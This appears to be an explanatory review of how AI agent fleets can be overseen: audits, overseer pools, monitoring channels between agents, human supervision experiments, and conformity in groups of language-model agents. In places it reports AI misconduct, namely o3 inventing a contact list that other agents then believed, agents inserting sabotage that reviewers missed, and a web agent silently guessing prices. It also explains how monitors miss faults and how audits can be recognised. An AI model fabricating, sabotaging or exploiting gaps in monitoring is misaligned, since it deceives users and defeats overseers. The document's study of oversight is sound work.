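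The method is hard to apply to AI agents because it requires software that always responds to the same input in the same way. Reid and colleagues point out that a system of AI agents may produce different outcomes from the same starting state. A witness therefore could not treat a different answer as proof of misconduct. There is also no reference copy that defines good behaviour. Another copy of the same model might repeat the fault, and the check would then miss it. Even in the original setting, Haeberlen and colleagues' method could detect only breaches of a protocol's rules, not behaviour that followed the rules but defeated their purpose. A faulty computer could also hide another's misconduct by not reporting messages that no correctly working computer saw.

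A language model can read a log and judge whether the conduct was acceptable, without replaying anything, but it may have the same blind spots as the agent under review. Reid and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 350 language models in which two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. They also warn that models tend to adopt the majority view, so monitors that discuss a case can lead one another to the wrong judgement.

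Shared blind spots reduce the value of each additional link. Suppose one AI overseer misses 10% of faults. Two independent overseers with that miss rate would miss 1%. If the second misses half of the faults that the first missed, they miss 5%, and if it misses all of them, the second link adds nothing. Reid and colleagues suggest using different models, hiding the monitors' answers from one another at first, and appointing one to argue against the majority. Different models are only a partial remedy, since Reid and colleagues also describe a case in which agents from several companies all accepted a contact list that one of the agents had invented.

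### Random audits

An auditor doesn't need a permanent link to any agent. Suppose ten auditors each examine ten of a company's 1,000 agents a day, chosen at random. An agent with a lasting fault has a 10% chance of being audited on any day, so it runs for ten days on average before its first audit. Even if every audit of a faulty agent finds the fault, about 12% of these agents are still undetected after 20 days. Auditing the agents in a fixed order would guarantee an audit within ten days but make its timing predictable.

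If the fleet grows to 10,000 and the company keeps the same ten auditors, the average delay rises to 100 days. Keeping the delay at ten days takes 100 auditors. Random audits require fewer overseers than other designs, but the number needed to keep the delay constant still grows in proportion to the fleet.

Faults that many agents share are an exception. If 5% of agents have the same fault, auditing 59 agents chosen at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one case, and the required sample is almost the same for a fleet of 1,000 agents as for one of 100,000. A company that runs many copies of one agent can therefore discover a common flaw with a small sample. To have the same chance of finding a single faulty agent among 1,000, it would have to audit 950.

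Brief faults are harder to catch, so audits are a poor safeguard against a single irreversible payment. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions in a day, one of them harmful, and an auditor reads 20 of the 200. If auditors have a 10% chance of picking that agent that day, and a 10% chance of finding the harmful action once they do, the overall chance of finding it is 1%.

For human employees, the possibility of an audit can matter more than the audit itself. Calvo and Wellisz showed in a 1978 model that control loss may limit the size of a firm if workers can tell when someone is monitoring them, but need not if they can't. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn think later mathematical work refuted this result. Even if it holds, it depends on workers having something to lose, and Reid and colleagues note that dismissal and liability don't deter AI agents. Hiding audits from agents is still useful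 because an agent that recognizes an audit may behave differently, and the audit then wouldn't show how it normally behaves.

### A shared pool of on-call overseers

When overseers act only on request, they can share the work. Suppose each agent needs one minute of help every two hours. Each agent then takes up 1/120 of a person's time, so 300 agents keep 2.5 people busy on average. Three people would have just enough time, but requests would often queue because they don't arrive evenly.

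Van Leeuwaarden, Mathijsen and Zwart (2017), in *Economies-of-scale in many-server queueing systems*, explain how many more people a company needs. Let *R* be the workload, measured as the average number of people busy. If requests arrive independently, the number in progress at any moment varies around *R* with a standard deviation of about √R. The safety margin should therefore be a multiple of √R:

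staff = R + z√R,

where a higher *z* means shorter waits. With z = 1, about 22% of requests have to wait in a very large pool. For 300 agents the rule gives 2.5 + 1.6, or 4.1, which rounds up to five people. For 3,000 agents it gives 25 + 5 = 30.

| Agents | Workload R | People on duty | Agents per person | Share of time busy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 2.5 | 5 | 60 | 50% |
| 3,000 | 25 | 30 | 100 | 83% |
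| 30,000 | 250 | 266 | 113 | 94% |

With ten times as many agents, the company needs only six times as many people, and the average wait is about three seconds in both cases. Ten separate pools of overseers, each serving 300 agents, would need 50 people instead of 30, because an overseer in one pool could be idle while agents queued in another. The rule is also reliable for small teams. *Dimensioning Large Call Centers* reports that its version of the rule gave the best number of staff, or missed it by one person, for centres from very small to extremely large.

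The margin grows with the square root of the fleet, but the workload grows in proportion to the fleet, so the total number of overseers grows faster than the square root. In this example, 120 agents fill one person's time, so no pool can exceed 120 agents per person. Most of the saving comes while the fleet is small, and the gain from 3,000 agents to 30,000 is small.

Even that gain may not be available with human overseers. The square-root rule saves staff by keeping them busier, and in both larger pools they would be busy more than 70% of the time, the limit suggested by the studies that Cummings and Mitchell cite. To stay below that limit, 3,000 agents need 36 people and 30,000 need 358. Above about 650 agents, the limit requires more people than the square-root rule does, so the number of overseers rises in direct proportion to the fleet.

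The rule also assumes that agents ask for help independently, but copies of one agent can fail together. If all 3,000 asked at once, 30 people would need 100 minutes to work through the queue, even with no other requests. *Staffing under Taylor's Law* finds that when arrivals vary more than independent ones would, the margin should grow as the workload raised to a power between 1/2 and 1. With a margin of R^0.75, for example, 3,000 agents would need 37 people.

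Another assumption, as *Capacity sizing under parameter uncertainty* points out, is that the company knows the average demand precisely. Suppose agents ask 20% more often than the company expected. The five people in the small pool would be busy 60% of the time and could cope. The 30 people in the large pool would have no spare time, and their queue would grow without limit. Large pools are more efficient because they have less slack, which also makes them more vulnerable to a wrong forecast.

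On-call oversight also shows that the number of links can be misleading. If any of 30 people may help any of 3,000 agents, the oversight graph has 90,000 links, but the overseers' work depends only on the number of requests. Because they respond only to requests, they never see an agent that goes wrong without asking for help. Finding those agents requires another method, such as audits.

### Watching the channels between agents

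These designs suggest an answer to how the oversight graph should grow, although it is an inference that nobody seems to have tested on real fleets. *Covering each agent needs only linear growth. Watching the channels between agents may need faster growth, because those channels are the real counterpart of social contacts.*

The first half follows from the arithmetic above. A fixed number of checkers per agent gives an exponent of 1, whether the checkers are people or other agents. Hierarchies add a constant percentage, and the most careful peer monitoring adds a logarithm. None of these designs produces exponents like those between 1.2 and 2 that Rocha and colleagues found in social networks.

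The second half rests on an analogy with contact networks among people and animals. Agents that work together connect because one has something another can use, which is more like how people and animals come into contact than how an overseer is assigned. If contacts per agent rise as the fleet grows, so does the number of channels per agent. For example, 1,000 agents with ten contacts each have 5,000 channels. If the fleet grew tenfold and contacts per agent also rose, it would have more than 50,000.

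| Exponent | Channels at 10,000 agents | Contacts per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 10 |
| 1.22 (online friendship) | 83,000 | 17 |
| 1.52 (spatial proximity) | 166,000 | 33 |
| 2 | 500,000 | 100 |

Over the same range, the number of first-layer overseers in a hierarchy with a span of ten rises from 100 to 1,000. The number of channels per overseer would stay the same only in the first row. It is not known which row applies to AI agents, and the animal data do not settle the question.

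Reid and colleagues give reasons to watch the channels between agents. They define a link as anything through which one agent affects another, including messages, calls between programs and files that several agents can read and write. Agents that each pass their own tests can still fail as a group, so checking them one by one may not be enough. Oversight can also fail even when every log is readable, because the reasoning behind a decision may be spread across many logs.

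In an experiment called the AI Village, OpenAI's model o3 made up a contact list of 93 people and asked another agent to look it up. That agent created an empty file with a matching name, and every agent that later came across the file took it as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for it, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. The belief spread through a shared folder without any message, so a monitor that read only messages could have missed how it spread. Checking where the file came from would have shown that it had no source.

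The work of monitoring might not grow as fast as the number of channels, because a monitor that reads messages is limited by how many messages there are. If each agent sends 100 messages a day, 10,000 agents send a million, whether each agent writes to ten others or to 1,000. The work of reading them grows faster than the fleet only if agents with more contacts also send more messages, or if the monitor has to compare messages from different channels to understand any of them.

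A company can also decide which channels exist. Reid and colleagues found that coding tools usually have one agent that hands tasks to several workers. If the workers communicate only with that agent, each new worker adds only one channel. With a shared message board, 1,000 agents likewise need 1,000 connections to the board instead of 499,500 to one another, and a monitor can watch just the board. But anything on the board can influence every agent, so a single false entry can spread much further.

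Reid and colleagues recommend giving overseers a map of how information flows between agents and having agents pass on work in a fixed format that people can read. Both make channels easier to watch. A company couldn't work out how many people it needs from either one, but with the map it could measure the exponent in its own fleet by counting active channels as the number of agents grows.

### When the load outgrows the reviewers

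*Flow-by-Flow* (August 2026) provides a way to combine these two kinds of growth. It defines the load on reviewers as the number of items, *V*, multiplied by the time that each takes to review properly, *L*. Careful review is possible only if

V × L ≤ C,

where *C* is the reviewers' available time. The paper concerns patent offices, courts and scientific journals, where anyone can submit as much as they like, and it calls the formula a hypothesis that nobody has yet calibrated.

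In a fleet, *V* should grow roughly in proportion to the number of agents. If a reviewer must look at what an agent's contacts sent it to judge an action, *L* could grow with the number of contacts per agent, which is proportional to N^(β−1). The load would then grow as N^β. Social scaling could therefore affect oversight even if every agent has exactly one overseer, though this is again an inference, not a result of the paper.

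The paper's main result is that hiring more reviewers only delays the problem if the load grows by a steady percentage. At 30% growth a year, doubling the number of reviewers gains 2.6 years, and permanently cutting the load by 95% gains 11.4 years. Halving the growth rate nearly doubles whatever time remains. For a fleet that grows by 30% a year, an exponent of 1.5 would raise the load's growth to 48% a year, and doubling the number of reviewers would then gain only 1.8 years.

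The proposed remedy caps the hours that reviewers work and makes everything else wait. Submissions that are unusually long or complex, or exceed a person's allowance, carry an extra burden, such as hours of waiting in person. The cap protects the quality of each review but not the speed, since the queue can grow without limit. If demand keeps growing by a steady percentage, the share of submissions that reviewers can accept falls towards zero.

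In a simulation with assumed values, the load first exceeded capacity after a median of eight years under this design, compared with five under hiring and training alone. If submitters learned to get around the complexity score within about six years, the advantage disappeared in most runs. Limiting the number of submissions was not enough on its own, because each one could become longer. A company that capped its number of agents might have the same problem, because each agent could do more.

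Unlike a patent office, a company decides how many agents to run, so the load can't outgrow the reviewers unless the company lets it. *Flow-by-Flow* excludes cases in which an institution controls its own volume, so the model is more useful to a company as a warning about planned growth than as a forecast.

Reid and colleagues propose a similar limit for AI agents to remedy what they call oversight saturation, in which agents act faster than people can review. A company would set a maximum load for each reviewer and level of risk, and track measures such as the age of the queue and the time spent on each approval. If the load exceeded the maximum, the system would have to slow down, pause less important agents or add reviewers. Automatic rules could handle low-risk, reversible actions, while people reviewed the rest and had the authority to stop agents and undo their work.

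Reid and colleagues give no figures for how well these proposals work, and only one of the proposals could supply them. In that test, a company would plant known errors among the items for review and count how many the reviewers catch, then give reviewers plenty of time for comparable cases and see how much better they do. Repeating this at every layer of a hierarchy would replace the assumed 90% with a measured rate. About 140 planted errors per layer would be enough to estimate a rate near 90% to within five percentage points.

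## Experiments with people supervising several machines

Most experiments on overseers measure how much work a person gets done with several machines at once, rather than how many errors the person misses, which is harder to count. Researchers began with simulated robots and have only recently turned to AI agents.

### Robots in a maze

Olsen and Wood studied how many robots one person could keep moving. Each participant had 18 simulated robots in a maze that stayed dark until a robot explored it, and had to get them to touch ten targets as quickly as possible. Participants directed a robot by dragging a marker to its destination. The simplest robots stopped at the first obstacle. A second type bounced off obstacles and kept going, and a third sensed its surroundings and planned a route.

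In early tests, some of the paid students made little effort, so Olsen and Wood had eight people race for cash prizes. They measured fan-out as the average number of robots in motion.

| Conditions | Simple robots | Bouncing robots | Planning robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% obstacles | 1.5 | 2.9 | 5.1 |
| 22% obstacles | 1.8 | 3.4 | 9.1 |
| 35% obstacles, scrolling needed | 1.1 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

Fan-out ranged from 1.1 to 9.1, even though the controls were the same throughout. People kept 78% more planning robots moving when there were fewer obstacles, and 22% fewer when the maze no longer fitted on the screen and they had to scroll. When the simple robots moved three times as fast, fan-out fell from 2.5 to 0.9, so people could not keep even one robot moving all the time. A faster robot reaches its next problem sooner, and the same may be true of a faster AI agent.

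These figures count all movement, useful or not. Since everyone had 18 robots, the races also cannot show whether a person with six would have found the targets just as quickly. Olsen and Wood had considered varying the number of robots per person to find the point at which results stopped improving, but thought this would take too many trials.

In *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, Crandall and Cummings (2007) had twelve people, mostly students, direct two, four, six or eight simulated robots in eight-minute sessions. The robots had to fetch objects from a maze and get out before it blew up. For each object, the participant also had to find a city on a map, a task that stood in for examining a camera image. The score was the number of objects collected minus the number of robots lost.

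The timings in the table come from their conference paper on the same experiment, *Developing Performance Metrics for the Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*. The last two columns are calculated from those timings.

| Robots | With the operator | Working alone | Waiting for help | Share of time waiting | Robots not waiting, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 s | 22 s | 9 s | 18% | 1.6 |
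| 4 | 17 s | 37 s | 27 s | 33% | 2.7 |
| 6 | 16 s | 45 s | 45 s | 43% | 3.4 |
| 8 | 16 s | 52 s | 68 s | 50% | 4.0 |

In an experiment by Crandall and Cummings, people collected just under eight objects with two robots and about three more with six or eight robots. Robot losses rose sharply between teams of four and six, so Crandall and Cummings put the best team size at four to six.

People had trouble dividing their attention among the robots before their output stopped rising. With four robots, each robot already spent a third of its time waiting, and people became worse at choosing which one to help as the team grew. Losses rose next, and the number of objects collected levelled off last. Judged by objects collected alone, the limit would be six robots, but people were already losing more robots at that size. The best team size also depends on how heavily the score weights losses. The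 score treated a robot as worth one object. If a robot had been worth ten, a team of four would probably have done better than a team of six.

None of the existing formulas predicted the limit reliably. The basic fan-out formula gave fewer than three robots when Crandall and Cummings used timings from the two-robot sessions, and 4.3 when they used timings from the eight-robot sessions. People with only two robots kept stepping in to change the robots' routes, which shortened the measured neglect time. The version that adds waiting time gave about two robots whatever the team size, far below the observed limit. A company could also underestimate its limit if it timed an overseer who has only two agents and checks them constantly.

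The results also don't fit neatly with the idea that people perform worse once they are busy more than 70% of the time. Judging by the timings, participants were busy about 74% of the time with two robots and 93% with eight. Yet they collected significantly more objects with four robots than with two, with no clear rise in losses. Much of the activity with two robots was optional, so being busy most of the time did not mean that people were overloaded.

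Whetten and colleagues compared 16 people working alone with 32 working in pairs, all using simulated robots to search for explosives. With six robots, someone working alone kept an average of 3.5 active, while each member of a pair kept 2.2 active. In a harder version with 14 robots, pairs found about 30 mines in 20 minutes, barely more than the 28 found by people working alone. But each member of a pair answered 42% more questions from a simulated commander than someone working alone did, and reported less mental work and time pressure.

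Whetten and colleagues attribute the small gain in mines found partly to the task, because most of the mines were near the buildings' entrances and the rest were harder to find. Adding a second person mainly gave the team spare attention. In an oversight job, that could justify the second person even if output hardly changes, because someone with time to spare is more likely to look into something odd.

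### Drones and missiles

People have supervised more machines when software did more of the work. In *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007) compared experiments that used simulated vehicles and recorded the most vehicles one person controlled effectively in each. They included a study of air traffic control because it involves similar work.

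| Vehicles | Role of the software | Most per person |
|---|---|---|
| Drone | Kept it in stable flight | 1 |
| Drones | Also helped with navigation, or gave alerts | 2 |
| Drones, including combat drones | Helped navigate and suggested actions | 4–5 |
| Search munitions | Navigated and coordinated | 8 |
| Aircraft under air traffic control | Helped controllers keep aircraft apart | 11 |
| Cruise missiles | Flew and navigated by themselves | 12 |

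The highest figure comes from Cummings and Guerlain, who tested operators with eight, 12 or 16 missiles. One person could control up to 12, so the exact limit is somewhere from 12 to 15. The operator dealt only with the mission, for example by changing a missile's target. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues point out that a fast missile on a one-way flight leaves little time or fuel for anything else. One person could handle so many missiles partly because there was little the person could do for each. A company could also raise its number of agents per overseer by giving overseers fewer chances to intervene, but that would hardly improve oversight.

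The table looks more precise than the evidence behind it. In most of the studies, an expert observer judged whether the operator had performed acceptably, rather than using a measure that could be compared across tasks. One of the studies with a limit of four seems to have tested no more than four drones. In another, the developers tried four, six and eight and settled on four for the final design. A later model that penalized missed targets and delays gave an optimum of two to four combat drones, with performance falling significantly beyond about five.

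Limits clustered at four or five machines per operator when the software helped with navigation and the operator approved its proposals. They reached eight to 12 only when the software navigated by itself or acted unless the operator vetoed it in time. To use the veto, the operator still has to notice what is happening. Cummings and Mitchell found their 36% loss of capacity in a system of this kind.

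Requiring a person's approval does not guarantee that they check the proposal either. In one experiment with combat drones, operators got used to accepting the software's proposals, which were usually correct, and attacked more things that were not targets. Vetoes also failed during the Iraq war, when the American Patriot missile system shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. Its operators had about 15 seconds to stop each launch and relied on confusing displays that were often wrong.

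The literature has grown since 2007 but is still small. In *How many Robots is too many?*, Rey-Becerra and Wischniewski searched for studies published since 2000 in which one person controlled several mobile robots. Only 35 of 658 records met their criteria, and the reviewers describe information about such systems as scarce. They recommend more research on unstudied industries and on differences between operators. The experiments above had samples of eight or 12 people, too few to measure differences between operators well.

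### Commanding a swarm

The largest number comes from field trials for OFFSET, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA. Adams and colleagues report that one person directed a swarm of more than 100 vehicles, over eight times as many as in the missile experiment.

A swarm commander gives orders to whole groups, so commanding more vehicles need not take more effort, but checking each one does. If the commander looked at 100 vehicles in turn for 16 seconds each, about as long as an interaction in Crandall and Cummings's larger teams, one round would take about 27 minutes. A vehicle that went wrong just after its turn could cause damage for that long before the commander looked at it again. A commander might also see that a group has finished searching a street without learning that one vehicle skipped a doorway, and would then have an oversight link to the group but not to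 the vehicle.

The trials show that one person can command 100 vehicles. They would help answer the oversight question only if somebody also counted the faults in individual vehicles and how many of those faults the commander noticed.

### Developers with several coding agents

Software developers now run several coding agents at once, each in its own session and usually on its own task. For *ParallelPilot*, published in September 2026, Microsoft researchers interviewed 14 people in their own organization who did this regularly, half of them doctoral interns. Eight typically ran three sessions at once, and most ran between two and four. Each person's maximum was generally between three and eight, although one person had also handed small, separate issues to 20 sessions in the cloud.

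These numbers show how many sessions people chose to run, which may be fewer than they could manage. The selection of participants also affects the numbers, because the researchers had invited people with extensive experience of running more than two sessions. A typical figure of three is therefore about the lowest they could have expected.

The developers usually started another session because they were waiting for the first one. To keep the work manageable, 11 of the 14 divided it so that agents would not touch each other's output. One found that when agents worked on overlapping parts of a project, reconciling their work took longer than doing the tasks one after another. Developers most often missed when an agent ran into an error or stopped to ask a question, and sometimes discovered much later that it had been waiting. Drone operators had the same trouble noticing idle vehicles.

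The researchers then built a tool that plans which tasks can run at the same time, logs each agent's work and shows on a dashboard which agents are busy, finished or need an answer. In August 2026 they tested it with 16 developers, nearly all of whom were fairly new to running agents in parallel. Each developer had 20 minutes with the tool to complete six small programming tasks, and 20 minutes without it to complete six tasks on another project. Half used the tool first.

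| Measure | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tasks completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Effort of keeping track of agents (1–7) | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Noticing when agents finished or needed help (1–7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Feeling in control (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Success in redirecting agents (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

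Throughput rose by 63%, and the peak number of agents rose by about one. The differences in control and in redirecting agents were not statistically significant. A moderate improvement in either might not have reached significance in a sample of 16, but any improvement was much smaller than the gain in noticing that an agent needed help.

The additional agent probably explains only part of the higher throughput. The peak number of agents rose by 41%, less than throughput did, and the tool also planned the work, which may have prevented conflicts between agents. The test compared work with the whole tool to work without it, so it cannot separate these effects. It may also understate the gain, because 14 of the 16 developers finished all six tasks with the tool and had nothing left to do.

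A bigger gap for oversight is that the study did not require anyone to review the code. The researchers confirmed that the developers had made the changes they reported, but did not measure how accurately people checked the agents' work. The developers also chose how many agents to run, so even with a count of missed errors, it would have been hard to tell whether running more agents caused more mistakes or whether more confident developers ran more agents.

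The interviews after the test raise some concerns. Two developers said that switching between sessions by hand had helped them remember what each agent was doing, which they no longer had to reconstruct for themselves with the dashboard. Another became less inclined to ask follow-up questions and inspect the work closely. Asked which setup made output easier to verify, nine of the 16 saw no difference, four preferred the dashboard and three preferred to work without it. Even when a dashboard shows that an agent has stopped, a developer needs to know the code to decide what the agent should do next.

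*ParallelPilot* also cites an experiment in which more than 100 developers worked with coding agents. About 94% failed to detect sabotage that an agent had inserted, and 56% accepted malicious code even when a monitor explicitly warned them. This happened mainly because they barely reviewed the code. People can evidently miss most of the serious faults even when they aren't supervising many agents.

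### Mistakes that reviewers missed

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied missed errors directly in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. They ran three studies with a web-browsing agent, each involving 12 employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. The agent had to put a pizza in an online shopping cart, collect every tuna appetizer from a recipe site and work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Participants could watch the agent, correct its plan or take over the browser. Even so, 16 of the 31 completed attempts ended with a wrong result. In the aquarium task, the agent guessed the price of a child's ticket six times when it could not find the price. Three participants noticed a guess, but none of them went on to get the right answer.

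Half of the results were wrong with only three tasks running, but nobody did the tasks one at a time for comparison, so it is unclear how many of the errors came from divided attention. The difficulty of the task also mattered, since the aquarium task went wrong in 10 of 12 attempts and the pizza task in 1 of 9.

The second study gave participants finished results and three kinds of summary. They recognized 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text that linked to the evidence, and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. Each format came with different tasks, so the comparison is only rough. Participants often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's steps looked reasonable, and the flowchart drew attention to those steps.

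In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the best features into a new interface and compared it with the original. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished results, four with each interface. Half the results were wrong.

With the new interface, people who correctly rejected a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average instead of 271. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, a difference too small to mean much in such a small study. Based on the published averages, the rise came entirely from participants no longer rejecting correct answers. They accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with each interface, and their average confidence when they did so was higher with the new one, at 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6.

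A company that judged the new interface by speed and confidence might give each reviewer more agents. Each reviewer would then accept more wrong answers in total, because the share they missed had not changed. Reviewing could be even harder in ordinary work, where usually far fewer than half the results are wrong.

### Looking for a fixed number or a power law

The number of machines a person could supervise varied widely across these experiments. The same people with the same controls kept between one and nine robots moving, depending on the robots and the maze. In other experiments, the limit was four to six robots, four or five drones, or 12 missiles. Most of the lower figures come from tasks in which every machine needed attention every minute or two. Three coding sessions would fit that pattern, but developers may have settled on three for other reasons, such as screen space.

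A power law does not fit well either. Crandall and Cummings's timings give the number of robots that were not waiting for help at four team sizes. On logarithmic axes, where a power law would have a constant slope, the slope falls from 0.69 between two and four robots to 0.63 between four and six, and 0.53 between six and eight, as expected if one person's time is limited.

A power law would give predictions that are far too high for large fleets. One drawn through the first and last data points predicts that a person with 1,000 robots would keep about 90 of them from waiting. But if each robot needs 16 seconds of attention for every 52 seconds it works on its own, a person has time for only about four.

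Olsen and Wood's own races fit their formula better, since fan-out rose roughly in proportion to activity time. Planning robots in the 35% maze stayed active 3.3 times as long as simple ones, and people kept 3.5 times as many moving. Much of this is arithmetic, because if a person gives an instruction every three seconds and each robot then moves for 15, five robots will be moving at any time. The relationship concerns how independent the robots are and gives no exponent for how oversight should grow with fleet size.

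These experiments could not have found an exponent for oversight links, because their design fixed the number of links. A single person was responsible for all the machines, so six machines meant six links and 12 machines meant 12. To learn how the number of links should grow, researchers would have to vary both the size of the fleet and the arrangement of overseers, then compare how many faults got through.

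Reliably measuring how often people miss rare faults takes far more time than measuring throughput. To have a good chance of telling a 10% miss rate from a 20% one, researchers need about 200 faults for each fleet size. If one result in 50 is faulty, people must review 10,000 results. At the speed of the reviewers in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study, that would take more than 600 hours, or over 50 hours for each of 12 participants. By comparison, the developers in the *ParallelPilot* test worked with agents for 40 minutes.

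## Experiments with groups of AI agents of different sizes

The experiments with human supervisors varied the number of machines under one person. Other researchers have varied the number of AI agents in a group and recorded whether the agents agree, how accurate they are and how much they communicate. Most of these experiments include no overseer, but they are relevant to oversight because they show what passes along the links between agents, which an overseer may have to watch.

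### A critical group size for language models

The closest thing to a Dunbar's number for AI comes from De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025), in *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, who tested whether a group can agree when it has no reason to prefer one option. All agents in a group run on the same language model. At the start, half hold an opinion called "k" and half an opinion called "z". Then:

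1. The program picks an agent at random.
2. It shows that agent a list of all the others, under random names, with the opinion each one holds.
3. The agent replies with the opinion it wants to support, which becomes its new opinion.
4. The program picks again, until everyone agrees or time runs out.

The agents keep no memory between turns. Models tend to have a slight bias towards one letter, so the program repeatedly swaps the two names at random to cancel this out.

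In one demonstration, 150 agents running on Llama 3 70B had ten turns each on average and failed to agree. The researchers split them into groups by opinion and started again with each group. The groups kept splitting until they were small, and one group of 25 quickly agreed.

Let *m* be the lead of the first opinion, so that *m* is 0 in an even split, 0.2 in a 60–40 split and 1 if everyone holds that opinion. For nearly all the models, the chance that an agent picks the first opinion follows an S-shaped curve,

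P(m) = ½[tanh(J·m) + 1].

The majority force, *J*, measures how strongly agents follow the majority. (The paper calls it β, the same symbol as the scaling exponent.) If *J* is 0, every choice is a coin toss. Faced with a 60–40 split, an agent joins the majority 60% of the time if *J* is 1 and 77% of the time if *J* is 3.

Physicists use the same curve to describe how atoms align in a magnet, and their results carry over. If *J* is below 1, the group stays close to an even split. Above 1 a majority forms, but complete agreement takes a stronger force. When everyone already agrees, the chance that an agent dissents on its turn is about e^(−2J), so a group of *N* has about N·e^(−2J) dissenters. That number is 1 when

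J = ½ log N,

using the natural logarithm. De Marzo and colleagues derive the same threshold from the size of random fluctuations. Above it, the time to reach agreement grows only with the logarithm of group size. Below it, the time grows exponentially, so large groups practically never agree. For most models *J* also falls as the group grows, and the critical group size is the point where it meets the threshold.

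| Model | Critical group size | J needed at that size |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | about 30 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o | about 80 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | about 1,000 | 3.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | above 1,000, the largest size tested | above 3.5 |

These figures are out of date, because all four models date from 2024 and far more capable ones have replaced them. They were also imprecise, because the critical size for a fixed *J* is e^(2J), so raising *J* from 2 to 3 increases it from 55 agents to 403. The time that 1,000 GPT-4 Turbo agents took to agree comes from a single simulation.

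Newer measurements exist, but none gives comparable sizes for the leading models of late 2026. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (Itkin, 2026) refits the majority force on six models and interprets the critical size as a limit on how narrow a majority an agent can perceive. Its threshold is *J* = 1, where only partial agreement appears, so its results can't be added to the table. It also finds that simple formulas like this one work best when every agent reacts to the same information about the whole group. If agents see only their neighbours, as they might in a large fleet, the formulas' errors don't necessarily shrink as the group grows.

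### Conformity is not capacity

De Marzo and colleagues compare their results with the human Dunbar's number, which they put at about 200, and conclude that the best models can coordinate in larger groups than people can. But Dunbar's number measures how many relationships a person can maintain, and the agents have no memory, so they keep no relationships. Each agent sees the opinions of all the others, so the experiment fixes its number of contacts at N − 1 in a group of N. The agents choose between two letters, neither of which is wrong, so there are no mistakes to catch. Nobody gave people the same task, and they could perhaps agree on a letter in groups far larger than 200 if everyone saw the current count.

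A one-line program that always copied the majority would have no critical size at all, and it would be useless as an overseer.

Strong conformity can even be a hazard. In a follow-up, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, tested nine models on 100 pairs of opposing opinions, such as renewable energy against fossil fuels. The models had real preferences between these, so the formula gains a bias, *h*:

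P(m) = ½{tanh[J·(m + h)] + 1}.

A bias of 0.2 affects an agent as much as a 60–40 majority would. Groups that started evenly divided moved to the opinion their model preferred. But if a large majority started with the other opinion, the group could keep that opinion. According to the paper's equations, this can happen with biases of up to 0.27 if *J* is 2, and up to 0.43 if *J* is 3. A stronger majority force therefore raises the critical group size and makes it easier for a group to get stuck with an opinion its members don't favour. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, more than 60% of the opinion pairs carried this risk.

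In one test, the researchers added 35 agents that never changed their minds to a group of 50. The 50 switched sides and did not switch back after the 35 were removed. The paper describes such attacks as needing only small numbers of agents, but 35 is 41% of the enlarged group. On renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect on a group of 50.

If AI overseers follow majorities in the same way, this supports Reid and colleagues' advice to hide monitors' answers from one another at first.

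### Group size in other tasks

The critical size depends on the task as well as the model. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) paired agents at random and had each choose one of two words. Both agents scored points if the words matched and lost points if they didn't, and each agent remembered its recent meetings. To simulate large groups without querying a model for every choice, the researchers made tables of how likely each model was to pick each word given every possible memory, then drew the agents' choices from those tables.

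In this game, GPT-4o groups reached agreement at every size tested, although the same model had a limit of about 80 agents in the game with lists. One likely reason is that each agent only has to respond to its latest partners instead of reading a list that grows with the group.

In small groups, chance often decided which word won, while in large enough groups the same word won every time. The size needed for this ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the pair of words. Groups sometimes settled on a different word from the one agents preferred by themselves. A single Llama 3.1 agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more leaned toward "gay". A company that had tested only one agent, or a group of four, would have predicted the wrong outcome for a larger group.

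Larger groups can also find it harder to agree at all. In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026), groups of small Qwen3 models had to settle on one of the numbers their members proposed at the start. With no hostile agents, groups of four succeeded in 46.6% of runs and groups of 16 in 33.3%.

Only the last of these tasks has a right answer, and even there any member's number would do. *Flag Game* (Pavlova and Tanaka, 2026), from Harvard and NTT Research, tested accuracy. It hides a country's flag and shows each agent a small part of it. The agents then exchange guesses and reasons, one speaker and one listener at a time. In groups of GPT-4o agents, accuracy was highest with 16 members and lower in larger groups.

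The larger groups agreed on wrong answers less often, but they more often split between the correct country and another plausible one. In one example, four agents had too little evidence, 16 correctly agreed on France, and 64 split between France and Peru.

This is partly because larger groups collect misleading evidence as well as good evidence. Suppose one in five agents sees a part of the flag that identifies it, and one in 20 sees a part that points to the wrong country.

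| Agents | Chance that someone has decisive evidence | Chance that someone has misleading evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 59% | 19% |
| 16 | 97% | 56% |
| 64 | nearly 100% | 96% |

Agents with misleading evidence keep repeating it, and those with no clear evidence keep copying both sides. In the paper's model, this behavior alone does not make average accuracy fall. The peak appears only after averaging over flags that differ in how much of the evidence is misleading.

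A divided group may be less dangerous than a small one that agrees on a falsehood, because an overseer can see the disagreement and know that something needs checking. But large groups were harder to correct. When Pavlova and Tanaka gave one agent in every eight a part that clearly identified the flag, accuracy rose by about 40 points in groups of eight but only 17 in groups of 128.

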